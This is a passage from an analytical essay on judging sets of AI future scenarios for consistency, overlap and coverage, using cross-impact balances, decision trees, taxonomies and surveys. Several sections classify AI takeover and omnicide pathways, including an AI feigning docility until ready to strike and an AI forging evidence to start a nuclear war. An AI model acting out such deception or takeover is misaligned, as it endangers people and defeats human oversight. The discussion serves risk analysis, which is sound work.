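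The rules rest on different kinds of reasons. CFG deleted worlds with neither automated research nor scalable alignment because alignment is less pressing when AI is weaker, which is a judgement of relevance. Taken literally, this rule deletes the world as it was in April 2025, when CFG closed its text, because AI agents had not tripled the speed of research and nobody had a method for scalable alignment. The only worlds without automated research that remain are those that have solved alignment. CFG presumably meant that alignment makes no difference without automated research, in which case it should have merged the two versions of each such world and left alignment open, which would still give a count of 210.

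The rule about rivalry is an empirical judgement. CFG argues that AI would be unlikely to become a national security priority unless automated research brought exponential gains. That may be right, but governments can race towards something nobody has built yet, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

The rule about the front-runner seems to follow logically, because if an American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, its lead over China can't be less than a year. But CFG's explanation of the rule describes a narrow US lead as one of *at least* a year, the opposite of the definition in its list. Under that wording, a single American company could satisfy both conditions and the rule would exclude nothing, so CFG must have meant the listed definition.

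Even with that definition, the rule removes a coherent world. Suppose a Chinese company is two years ahead of everyone else. That company is a clear front-runner, and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of China because it is behind. The rule therefore removes this world unless a safety agreement exists. CFG might instead count a lead as narrow only if the Americans are in front. The rule would then keep this world, but it would have the same code as one in which an American company is two years ahead.

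The rule about open weights has a more serious slip. CFG writes that it left out the case of powerful open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy and the list had to stay manageable. But the pair it lists for deletion is open weights with *inadequate* guardrails, where misuse is most likely. Deleting open weights with adequate guardrails would fit the explanation better. That would also leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would not be in CFG's current set.

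Even the corrected pair wouldn't quite work, because the definition of guardrails covers closed models and biological design tools. A company's own chatbot could be well protected while criminals misuse someone else's open model. The published stories suggest that CFG followed its explanation rather than its code. In the ending "Decentralised Mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open model, and hackers use the altered versions for a wave of automated attacks.

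The four rules also allow some strange combinations. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do office tasks of more than five steps. In 48, the US and China escalate their race while bound by an agreement that limits AI development. Neither pairing is strictly impossible. Washington and Moscow signed arms-control treaties during the Cold War, and an AI might be excellent at research but bad at routine office work. But a judge who rejected both pairings would remove 108 combinations, allowing for overlap, which is more than half the list.

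From here on, CFG relied on judgement. It grouped the remaining combinations into clusters and asked whether changing one parameter would change a cluster's policy implications or only vary the same story. It aimed for at most ten scenarios, to avoid overloading readers, and arrived at ten initial narratives, which it revised after outside experts commented. In the first version of the Arms Race scenario, escalating competition led to acute conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the scenario now has an ending for each. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

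The exclusion rules shrank the list by a factor of about 2.4, to 210 combinations, and judgement shrank it by a further factor of 21, to ten stories. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and get the same 210 combinations, but a different team could choose ten other stories from them, because that choice depends on what the team finds important.

### Adding up the influences

Two parts of a scenario can occur together even if one makes the other less likely. A safety agreement is possible during an AI race, for example, but the race makes it harder to reach and keep. Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, takes account of these influences.

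In cross-impact balance analysis, experts first rate how strongly each value of one parameter promotes or restricts each value of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3 (Weimer-Jehle, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, 2009). To test a combination, the analyst takes one parameter at a time and scores each value it could have by adding up the ratings for the influence of the other parameters' chosen values on it. The combination is consistent if, for every parameter, the chosen value scores at least as high as every alternative.

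This example uses three parameters and invented ratings. Each number is the influence on "yes" or "high", and the influence on "no" or "low" is the same number with the opposite sign.

| If the world has | Influence on automated research | Influence on high rivalry | Influence on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | | +2 | −1 |
| No automated research | | −1 | 0 |
| High rivalry | +2 | | −2 |
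| Low rivalry | −1 | | +1 |
| A treaty | −2 | −2 | |
| No treaty | +1 | +1 | |

One possible world has automated research, high rivalry and no treaty. High rivalry adds 2 to automated research and the lack of a treaty adds 1, so automated research gets +3 and its absence gets −3. High rivalry also gets 2 + 1 = +3. A treaty gets −1 − 2 = −3, so the lack of one gets +3. The combination is consistent because each chosen value has a higher sum than its alternative. The table below shows the same calculation for all eight combinations. A negative sum favours "no" or "low", and zero favours neither value.

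| Automated research | Rivalry | Treaty | Sum for automated research | Sum for high rivalry | Sum for a treaty | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | No | +3 | +3 | −3 | Yes |
| No | Low | Yes | −3 | −3 | +1 | Yes |
| Yes | High | Yes | 0 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Yes | Low | Yes | −3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Yes | Low | No | 0 | +3 | 0 | No |
| No | High | Yes | 0 | −3 | −2 | No |
| No | High | No | +3 | 0 | −2 | No |
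| No | Low | No | 0 | 0 | +1 | No |

Two combinations pass the cross-impact balance test: an all-out race, and a calm world with a treaty. A judge using pairwise deletion to reject only the pairing of high rivalry with a treaty would have kept six of the eight combinations. Pairwise deletion tests whether values can coexist, while cross-impact balances test whether they support one another well enough to last.

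Some failures are worse than others. For each parameter, Weimer-Jehle measures the gap between the sum for the chosen value and the sum for its best alternative, and the largest gap is the combination's inconsistency. In the last row, "no treaty" has a sum of −1 and "treaty" has +1, so the inconsistency is 2, compared with 6 for each of the other five failures. That row's combination of no automated research, no intense rivalry and no treaty roughly describes the world in 2020. When a filter rejects a combination so close to the starting point, either the starting point was unstable or one of the ratings is wrong. Lowering the influence of low rivalry on a treaty from +1 to 0 would let this combination pass.

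The world can also pass through an inconsistent combination. In Weimer-Jehle's succession procedure, the analyst moves every parameter to its favoured value, recalculates the sums and repeats until nothing changes. A world with high rivalry but no automated research and no treaty moves to automated research, and so becomes the all-out race. If a parameter stays where it is when its values tie, four of the eight starting points end in the race and the other four in the calm world with a treaty.

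The method can also reveal connections that nobody rated. In Weimer-Jehle's example, each of five acquaintances can agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Only two of these are consistent. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other.

### A test of the climate scenarios

In 2000, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios based on four storylines about how population, the economy and technology might develop. Researchers around the world used them, although critics complained that this way of writing storylines did little to prevent contradictions. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, checked the set with cross-impact balances. They found that the four principal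 storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive futures.

The gap is the more interesting result. Schweizer and Kriegler used a consistency check, usually thought of as a way to reject scenarios, to find futures that the panel had neglected. They could do this because a computer can score every combination, including those that no author thought to write about. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) quotes the researcher Eric Kemp-Benedict's comment that even the best writing teams can benefit from this kind of guidance. The test is limited, though, because people made both the storylines and the table of ratings used to score them. A bad score may mean that the storyline contradicts itself or that the table is wrong.

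Someone could run the same test on the UK government's 2026 AI scenarios. These have six parameters with five levels each, so the test would need 30 × 25 = 750 ratings, after which a computer could quickly score all 15,625 combinations. The result would show whether very capable AI with little adoption, which the published set leaves out, is inconsistent. The ratings would be the hard part, because the middle levels of the scales have no published definitions.

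### When judges disagree

The treaty example used ratings from one imaginary judge, who thought that rivalry makes a treaty less likely. A second judge might agree with the first on everything else but think that rivalry makes a treaty more likely, because countries don't need arms-control treaties with their friends. She would rate the influence of high rivalry on a treaty as +2 instead of −2, and the influence of low rivalry as −1 instead of +1.

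The second judge also ends up with two consistent combinations. One is automated research and high rivalry with a treaty, and the other has none of the three. No combination passes both judges' tests. If the judges compromise by averaging their ratings, rivalry has no influence on a treaty, and both of the first judge's combinations pass but only one of the second's. Automated research and high rivalry with a treaty, the most distinctive result of the second judge's view, no longer passes. A reader who saw only the averaged table would not know that anyone had argued for it.

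Real panels do something similar when they have to agree on one number. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report other researchers' warning that a consensus rating may just be a majority vote, or may reflect who has power in the room. They also cite Kemp-Benedict's concern that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table shape the results. He writes that this is true of many foresight methods, but that here the formal apparatus hides it. As a remedy, they mention analysing dissenting views separately. This takes more time, but it seems worthwhile for AI, because experts disagree about basic matters such as whether competition makes developers careless. An evaluator could then report which scenarios pass under every table, which pass under only some, and which rating accounts for the difference.

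### Language models as raters

Rating pairs is slow. According to Weimer-Jehle and colleagues, a typical cross-impact study has 10 to 20 parameters with two to four values each, and the time required is one of the method's main drawbacks. Some teams have therefore used language models for part of the rating.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude in their study of the distant future. Claude wrote short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair, and the researchers reviewed the arguments and set the final scores. They found that this saved considerable time, although some of Claude's assessments were wrong. They did this work by 2024, and models have improved so much since then that their experience is a poor guide to how many mistakes a current one would make. Their division of labour is still useful because some of the questions have no known answer. Nobody knows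 whether rivalry promotes treaties, for example, so even a model that makes no factual mistakes has to assume an answer, and somebody should know which answer it assumed.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for the whole job. The model played five experts on Germany's energy transition, with specialities such as policy, infrastructure and social behaviour. The simulated panel chose 15 parameters with three values each, then rated the influence of each value on every value of the other parameters. This required 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 ratings, far more than most human panels would have the patience for. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue, not to converge too quickly, and to note any dissent before agreeing on a rating. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words.

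Ross and Ross also had the panel state its confidence in each rating, from 1 to 5. The analysis drew each rating at random from a distribution around the agreed number, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident ratings and 1.5 for the least confident. On a scale from −3 to +3, an uncertain rating of +1 would quite often come out negative. They also added random shocks to the table and recorded how often a scenario remained consistent. This improves on a plain pass or fail because a scenario that stays consistent in 95% of the runs deserves more trust than one that does so in 30%, at least if the confidence ratings are meaningful.

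That "if" matters because the ratings, the dissent and the confidence all come from one model. Five characters played by that model share its training and its blind spots, and may disagree only as much as the instructions tell them to. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help somewhat, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. For AI scenarios, a current model was probably also trained on *AI 2027* and many of the sets it would be checking. If its ratings show that automated research goes together with an arms race, they may be repeating an assumption from those scenarios.

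A quick check would be to have several people rate a sample of the pairs without seeing the model's answers. If the same scenarios pass with either set of ratings, it hardly matters whether people or the model rated the pairs. If not, the experts' time would be best spent on the pairs where the ratings differ.

### What if the filter removes the future that happens?

Judges can only go by how they think people and institutions behave, so a consistency filter tends to delete the futures that would surprise them. In 2010, a sensible judge might well have rejected a scenario in which the heads of the leading AI companies warn that AI could cause human extinction while their companies race to build it. Both have been true since at least 2023. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues record a version of this objection, which is that even if analysts have good reasons to exclude a scenario, discussing it might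 have been fruitful, and leaving it out can narrow the debate.

The loss is more serious when a set feeds into a risk assessment. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, point out that risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be too high but mustn't be too low, and argue that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a problem for this purpose. If an analyst deletes a combination in which millions of people die, that combination contributes nothing to the estimated risk, however likely it was.

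Defenders of the method reply that unaided intuition misses even more. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues write that the few studies comparing the two approaches suggest that cross-impact balances regularly turn up futures that discussion groups overlooked, as happened with the climate scenarios. They also suggest letting people develop their visions without worrying about consistency, then using the ratings to identify the obstacles. For example, in the first judge's table, a treaty in the middle of an AI race has a sum of −3, of which −2 comes from rivalry and −1 from automated research, so rivalry is the bigger obstacle to that treaty.

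This is a good answer for a method that searches the whole space of combinations. It is less useful for a short list of exclusion rules like CFG's, which can only rule futures out, and it doesn't address change. Ross and Ross acknowledge that cross-impact balances identify stable states and don't model sharp breaks with the existing order. They add that a consistent combination may still make an incoherent story. Many AI scenarios describe such a break, and a takeoff could pass through several combinations that would never last but could do enormous damage in a year. Abdelwahed and colleagues instead check consistency over a sequence of events.

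A more cautious filter would permanently delete only contradictory combinations. It would keep the implausible ones on a separate list, with the reason for rejecting each, so that someone could revisit those that would do the most harm if the judges were wrong. For CFG, a good one to revisit first would be the world in which a Chinese developer is far ahead and no safety agreement exists.

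## Do the scenarios overlap, and do they leave anything out?

A consistency check covers one scenario at a time. Even if every scenario in a set passes, two of them may describe the same future, and the future that actually happens may fit none of them. To be a partition, the set must also be mutually exclusive, so that each possible future fits at most one scenario, and exhaustive, so that each fits at least one.

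A single counterexample is enough to show that a set of scenarios overlaps or has a gap. To look for overlap, an evaluator tries to describe a future that meets the definitions of two scenarios. Five scenarios form only 10 pairs, so this is quick. To look for a gap, the evaluator tries to describe a future that meets none of the definitions. This is harder because nobody has a list of all possible futures, so failing to think of a counterexample doesn't prove much.

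The result also depends on what counts as a different future. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat two scenarios as different only if their outcomes differ on the analyst's parameters, so a slow and a sudden route to the same outcome count as one scenario. A set of end states needs a date. Otherwise "AI causes mass unemployment" and "AI brings full employment" could both come true, one in 2032 and the other in 2045.

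Overlaps and gaps between scenarios both distort probabilities. An overlap counts some futures twice, so the total can exceed 100%. A gap is harder to notice because the total looks right. Suppose a forecaster gives scenario A 30%, scenario B 30% and everything else 40%, but the questionnaire offers only A and B and requires a total of 100%. She will probably write 50% for each. Readers will then overestimate how likely she thinks each scenario is, and no scoring rule can recover her actual beliefs.

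### Five worlds and the futures between them

*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023) borrows its format from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, where Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds in 1995. His worlds corresponded to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, but the AI scenarios are less strictly separated.

| World | What happens |
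|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and has a limited impact |
| Futurama | AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better, and remains a tool |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology brings surveillance, job losses and wealth for a tiny elite |
| Singularia | AIs far beyond human ability treat people as benevolent gods would |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs far beyond human ability cause human extinction |

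Aaronson and Barak say that their list isn't exhaustive, that the future could be a mixture of the worlds, and that humanity could move from one world to another. Two readers could also agree on every fact about a future and still put it in different worlds. Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, much as people disagree about whether today's economy is a triumph or a disgrace. In the comments, the physicist John Preskill asked where the world was in which people become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

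Aaronson also suggested that the worlds are points on a continuum, since a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively a Singularia. A continuum can still be divided into separate categories, as the law divides people into minors and adults by age, but this requires a threshold, and the five worlds have none.

Another commenter proposed a sixth world, "Suffocalypse", in which AIs care enough about people to keep them alive but do so in horrible conditions. The post's flowchart divides outcomes by whether AI fizzles and whether civilisation recognisably continues, then by whether they are good or bad. Read strictly, it puts Suffocalypse in the same box as extinction, but the written description of that box's scenario, Paperclipalypse, doesn't fit because people survive in Suffocalypse. The flowchart's boxes come close to covering every outcome without overlapping, but the written scenarios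 don't.

Forecasters have nevertheless used the five worlds as if they covered everything. By August 2025, 245 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), giving Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. In a similar Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, traders at one point gave AI-Fizzle 6%, Futurama 36%, AI-Dystopia 9%, Singularia 19% and Paperclipalypse 30%. The Manifold probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a mixture or a sixth world.

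If none of the options applies, the market's creator will choose the closest one. The 36% for Futurama therefore includes any unlisted future that the creator would consider closest to Futurama. The "best matching" wording in the survey by Murphy and colleagues creates the same problem. The creator also plans to use the market's probabilities to help decide the result, so an ambiguous future may be judged to match whichever world traders already favoured. The difference between 26% and 9% for AI-Dystopia is also hard to interpret, because the two groups may have expected different futures, or they may have expected similar futures and disagreed about what to call a dystopia.

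### Trees of yes-or-no questions

A series of yes-or-no questions can produce a partition. Safety engineers use this principle in fault trees, which start from a failure and branch into the conditions that could produce it. If the answers at each branching point cover every possibility, so do the end points.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses such a tree to classify harm that AI causes to a whole society. Its five yes-or-no questions give six categories, one for each "no" and one for the last "yes".

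| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Next question |
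| Were they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Type 6: state weaponisation |

The order of the questions matters because the last four only make sense if somebody in particular created the AI. Type 1 covers cases where nobody in particular did. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They call Type 1 a hedge against gaps in the other five types. They also criticise Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy for lacking such a category, because it assumed that an AI system's creators share an intention.

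The scenarios in a tree can overlap when its questions are unclear. Suppose that half of a company's leaders expect its new model to be dangerous and the other half don't. The third question then has no definite answer, so one careful reader might choose Type 3 and another Type 4. The last question would have no definite answer for a laboratory that a company and a defence ministry run together.

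The names of the categories can also mislead. If a terrorist used an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan an attack that killed thousands, the attack would belong to Type 4, along with pollution and misinformation. This is because the tree's questions are about the AI's creators, who in this case foresaw some risk and intended no harm. Most people would look for the attack under Type 5, criminal weaponisation, and a reader who counted only Type 5 cases to estimate the risk from terrorism would miss it.

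*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) organises probabilities in a tree. (People who work on AI risk use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) The first question is whether transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period. The next questions are whether this AI takes over the most important decisions, whether its goals conflict with human flourishing and, if they don't at first, whether it fails to correct them as circumstances change. An AI that does correct them is "corrigible". The probabilities that the four answers are yes are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, each conditional on reaching that question.

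| Outcome | Probability | If all four are 50% | If they are 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p₁ | 50% | 0% |
| Transformative AI, no takeover | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% | 70% |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% | 9% |
| Takeover by an aligned AI that isn't corrigible | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6.25% | 10.5% |
| Takeover by an aligned, corrigible AI | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6.25% | 10.5% |

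Growiec and Prettner define p(doom) as the sum of the third and fourth outcomes, which is about 19% in the first of their two illustrative cases and 20% in the second. The risk is almost the same, but in the first case transformative AI has an even chance of not arriving, while in the second it certainly arrives and people usually remain in control. The tree also ensures that the five outcomes add up to 100%, whatever four probabilities somebody puts in. This rules out totals like the 151% for timelines in the survey by Kilian and colleagues, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

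The weak point is the second outcome, "no takeover". Growiec and Prettner write that without a takeover there is no existential risk from AI. But they say in their introduction that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk is therefore higher than their analysis implies. If a terrorist group used transformative AI to design a pandemic that killed everyone, that future would fall under "no takeover" and add nothing to p(doom).

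How much this matters depends on the probability of no takeover. Suppose that misuse or accidents ended humanity in one in ten of the futures without a takeover. In the first case, those futures have a probability of 25%, so p(doom) would rise from about 19% to 21%. In the second, they have a probability of 70%, so it would rise from about 20% to 27%. The two cases looked equally dangerous only because the tree assigned no risk to futures without a takeover. An evaluator who has checked that a tree covers every future should also check what the analyst assumes about each end point.

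### The first category that fits

Overlapping categories can also become mutually exclusive if everyone puts each case in the first category that fits it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses this rule for omnicide, meaning an event that kills all or almost all humans. The first category is omnicide without any intent to kill. The other four, in order, are intentional omnicide by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, and by AI itself. Critch and Tsimerman argue that every AI-driven omnicide fits at least one of the five.

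A war that an AI provokes can fit two categories at once. Suppose an AI system wants humanity dead and forges evidence that one nuclear power is about to attack another. Both states launch their missiles, and almost everyone dies. The first category doesn't apply, because there was an intent to kill. The states meant to kill only each other's people, but Critch and Tsimerman adopt the legal idea of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd has committed mass murder. The war therefore counts as intentional omnicide by states. It also fits the description of intentional omnicide by AI, because the AI meant to kill everyone and no human did.

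Under the rule, this war counts as omnicide by states because states come before AI on the list. If AI came first, the same war would count as omnicide by AI. If the false evidence had come from a malfunction instead of forgery, the order wouldn't matter, because only the states would have intended to kill anyone.

The effect on probabilities can be large. For example, among 100 equally likely futures, states alone might intend the killing that leads to omnicide in 10, an AI alone in 10, and both in 20.

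| | States listed first | AI listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Omnicide by states | 30 | 10 |
| Omnicide by AI | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The total is the same under either order, but states look three times as dangerous as AI under one and a third as dangerous under the other. A government that saw only the first column might spend on arms control and hotlines, while one that saw only the second might spend on controlling AI systems. In the 20 shared futures, either measure might have prevented the war, but neither column shows this. An evaluator can find such cases by reversing the list and seeing which futures change category. It makes sense to report these separately, as "both", before anyone assigns probabilities.

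None of this is a serious problem for Critch and Tsimerman's own purpose, which is to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They point out that survival requires blocking all five pathways, and the order doesn't matter if the aim is to block them all.

The first-match rule also doesn't determine what belongs in each category. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, governments use military force against robotics companies, and one desperate company releases pathogens that kill most of humanity. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as omnicide by an institution, presumably because a company released the pathogens. But the governments also intended to kill, and the company might never have released anything if they hadn't attacked. If the governments' intent counts, the story belongs under states, which come earlier in the list. Counting only the intent behind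 the fatal act would settle this story, but it would also make the provoked war a clear case of omnicide by states, whatever the order of the list.

Finally, a list can be exhaustive for one question but not for a similar one. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because nobody is killed. Their five categories may cover every omnicide, but someone studying human extinction would need to add these cases.

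### Something else

A first-match rule removes overlaps but doesn't fill gaps. The simplest way to fill them is to add a residual category, such as "something else", for every future that fits none of the named scenarios. Together, the rule and the category can turn almost any list into a partition. But somebody has to judge how much the residual category contains, and people seem to be bad at this.

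Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also reports the results. One group of students saw six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that left out three of the named causes. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category on their tree.

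| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

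The first shortened tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree, "all other problems" should have risen to 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%. People who saw the shortened tree put it at only 14% and assigned most of the missing share to the causes still listed. On the second shortened tree, "all other problems" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%.

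The researchers repeated the study with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. On the first shortened tree, the mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics on the full tree and 16 on the shortened one. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

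People who saw a shortened tree gave the car a lower overall chance of failing, so leaving out scenarios could make the overall danger seem smaller. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made that type of problem seem more important. A set with three scenarios about misaligned AI and one about war may therefore make misalignment seem more likely to readers without giving them any new evidence.

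In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios" (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They received 75 responses. In the first scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, many AIs seek influence and eventually push people aside. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The fourth is a war that AI makes possible, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

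The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%, the highest of the six. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The figures are out of date, since they came before most of today's AI systems and many of the published scenario sets, but they show that specialists in 2020 thought their own list of dangers was seriously incomplete.

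It's unclear whether 20% was high enough. Six equal shares would be about 17% each, so a respondent with no idea what to write could have given nearly the same number. Most respondents didn't divide the total evenly, since 89% gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. But their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and if they were at all like the mechanics, even 20% was too low. The number of scenarios named for each kind of risk may also have affected the answers. Three of the five were about misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%. A survey with one scenario for misaligned AI and three for misuse might have produced a lower total for misaligned AI.

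The survey's scenarios also overlapped, although some definitions were meant to prevent this. The scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases in which either of the first two scenarios also occurred, and the misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that AI had made possible. These exclusions work like a first-match rule, but they didn't cover every pair. A hostile AI that took over by provoking a nuclear war could fit both the first scenario and the war scenario, because deliberate human actions would be the immediate cause. Schuett later acknowledged in the comments that overlap between scenarios was one of the survey's limitations.

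One way to keep people from underestimating the residual is to ask what they would put in it, so that they think about it before estimating how likely it is. If several of them describe the same future, that future should become a named scenario, though the residual will never be empty.

### Complete lists that say very little

It is easy to create categories that cover every case without overlapping but aren't useful. Critch and Russell point out that one could classify AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every disaster would fit exactly one category, but knowing which one wouldn't make anyone safer.

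Daniel Paleka made a related objection to the five worlds of Aaronson and Barak, who had chosen extreme cases that look far apart. Paleka argued that the worlds classify outcomes rather than the circumstances that lead to them, and that two almost identical situations could end in different worlds because one person made a different decision. Someone who has to act now can't use the outcome as a guide. Paleka reposted the comment under *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak* and added that the list offered very little insight for actual work on AI.

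Aaronson and Barak connect their worlds to decisions. In Futurama, they would want rules against concentrated power to keep that world from turning into AI-Dystopia, whereas in Paperclipalypse anything short of an enforced worldwide halt might be futile. To choose between these policies, a regulator would need to know which world was coming. But by their own account, the AIs of Paperclipalypse might pretend to be docile tools, as in Futurama, until they were ready to strike. The two worlds would then look the same during the years when regulation could still make a difference. The five worlds are more useful to people who only have to prepare for the results, such as a pension fund manager checking whether the fund would survive an AI-Fizzle.

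Critch and Russell accept that an exhaustive list can be useless, but argue that a good one reveals new risks or suggests ways to intervene. Their main evidence is Type 1, the first "no" in their tree, which covers catastrophes where nobody in particular is to blame. They note that most research on AI catastrophes had concentrated on a single misaligned system. Their example of Type 1 is the "production web", in which companies automate their management and then trade mostly with other automated companies, because those are faster. The companies eventually supply one another with everything they need, and use up farmland, water and oxygen that people depend on. No single company planned this, so correcting one company's AI wouldn't stop it.

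The tree may not have led anyone to this idea. Critch had already published stories about AI failures in 2021, so the tree may have just provided a category for a risk he knew about. Even so, an empty category prompts people to look for a story that fits it, which a list of familiar scenarios doesn't do.

An evaluator can apply Critch and Russell's standard to each question in a tree by asking what anyone would do differently if the answer changed. The prime-number question fails this test, but their question about state actors passes because police can arrest a criminal group, while responding to another country's army requires diplomacy or deterrence.

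## How is coverage judged when the futures cannot all be listed?

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 scenarios developed by the President's Homeland Security Council to decide what emergency services across the country should be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this set skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. Their own library of AI crises has a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no features.

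The skew in that list was smaller than the count of scenarios suggests. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful in any kind of disaster. Searching a collapsed building, for example, is much the same job after a bomb as after an earthquake. The main exception was prevention, which is possible for terrorist attacks but not for hurricanes.

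Funding was even more focused on terrorism. The department had awarded $11.3 billion in four years, mostly to prepare for terrorism, and local officials told GAO that this emphasis was too heavy. The scenarios don't fully explain it, since Congress and the president had asked for a special emphasis on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck seven weeks after the date of the audit. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would argue for years about how much the department's policies had helped or hindered the emergency services. One of the 15 scenarios was a hurricane, so including a future in a set doesn't ensure that anyone prepares for it.

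The AI set by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has ten stories drawn from 512 combinations, so its gaps are much harder to spot than an imbalance of 12 to 3. Reading all 512 would take too long, but an evaluator can still measure how well a small sample represents them.

### Every pair at least once

When a program has too many settings to test every combination, software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means that every pair of values from different settings appears in at least one test. The same standard works for scenarios. A set with pairwise coverage includes at least one scenario with open weights and a safety agreement, at least one with open weights and no agreement, and so on for every other pair.

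CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters form 144 pairs of values, and each scenario contains 36 of them. By that count four scenarios might be enough, but they can't avoid repeating some pairs. In 1973 Gyula Katona and, independently, Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer proved how many are needed. With n scenarios, it is possible to cover every pair for up to C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) yes-or-no parameters. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Five scenarios can handle C(4, 3) = 4 parameters and six can handle C(5, 3) = 10, so nine parameters need six scenarios. (Mathematicians call such a set a covering array.)

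| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Automated research | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Guardrails | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Scalable alignment | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Narrow US lead | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Clear front-runner | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Open weights | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
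| US–China rivalry | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Safety agreement | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

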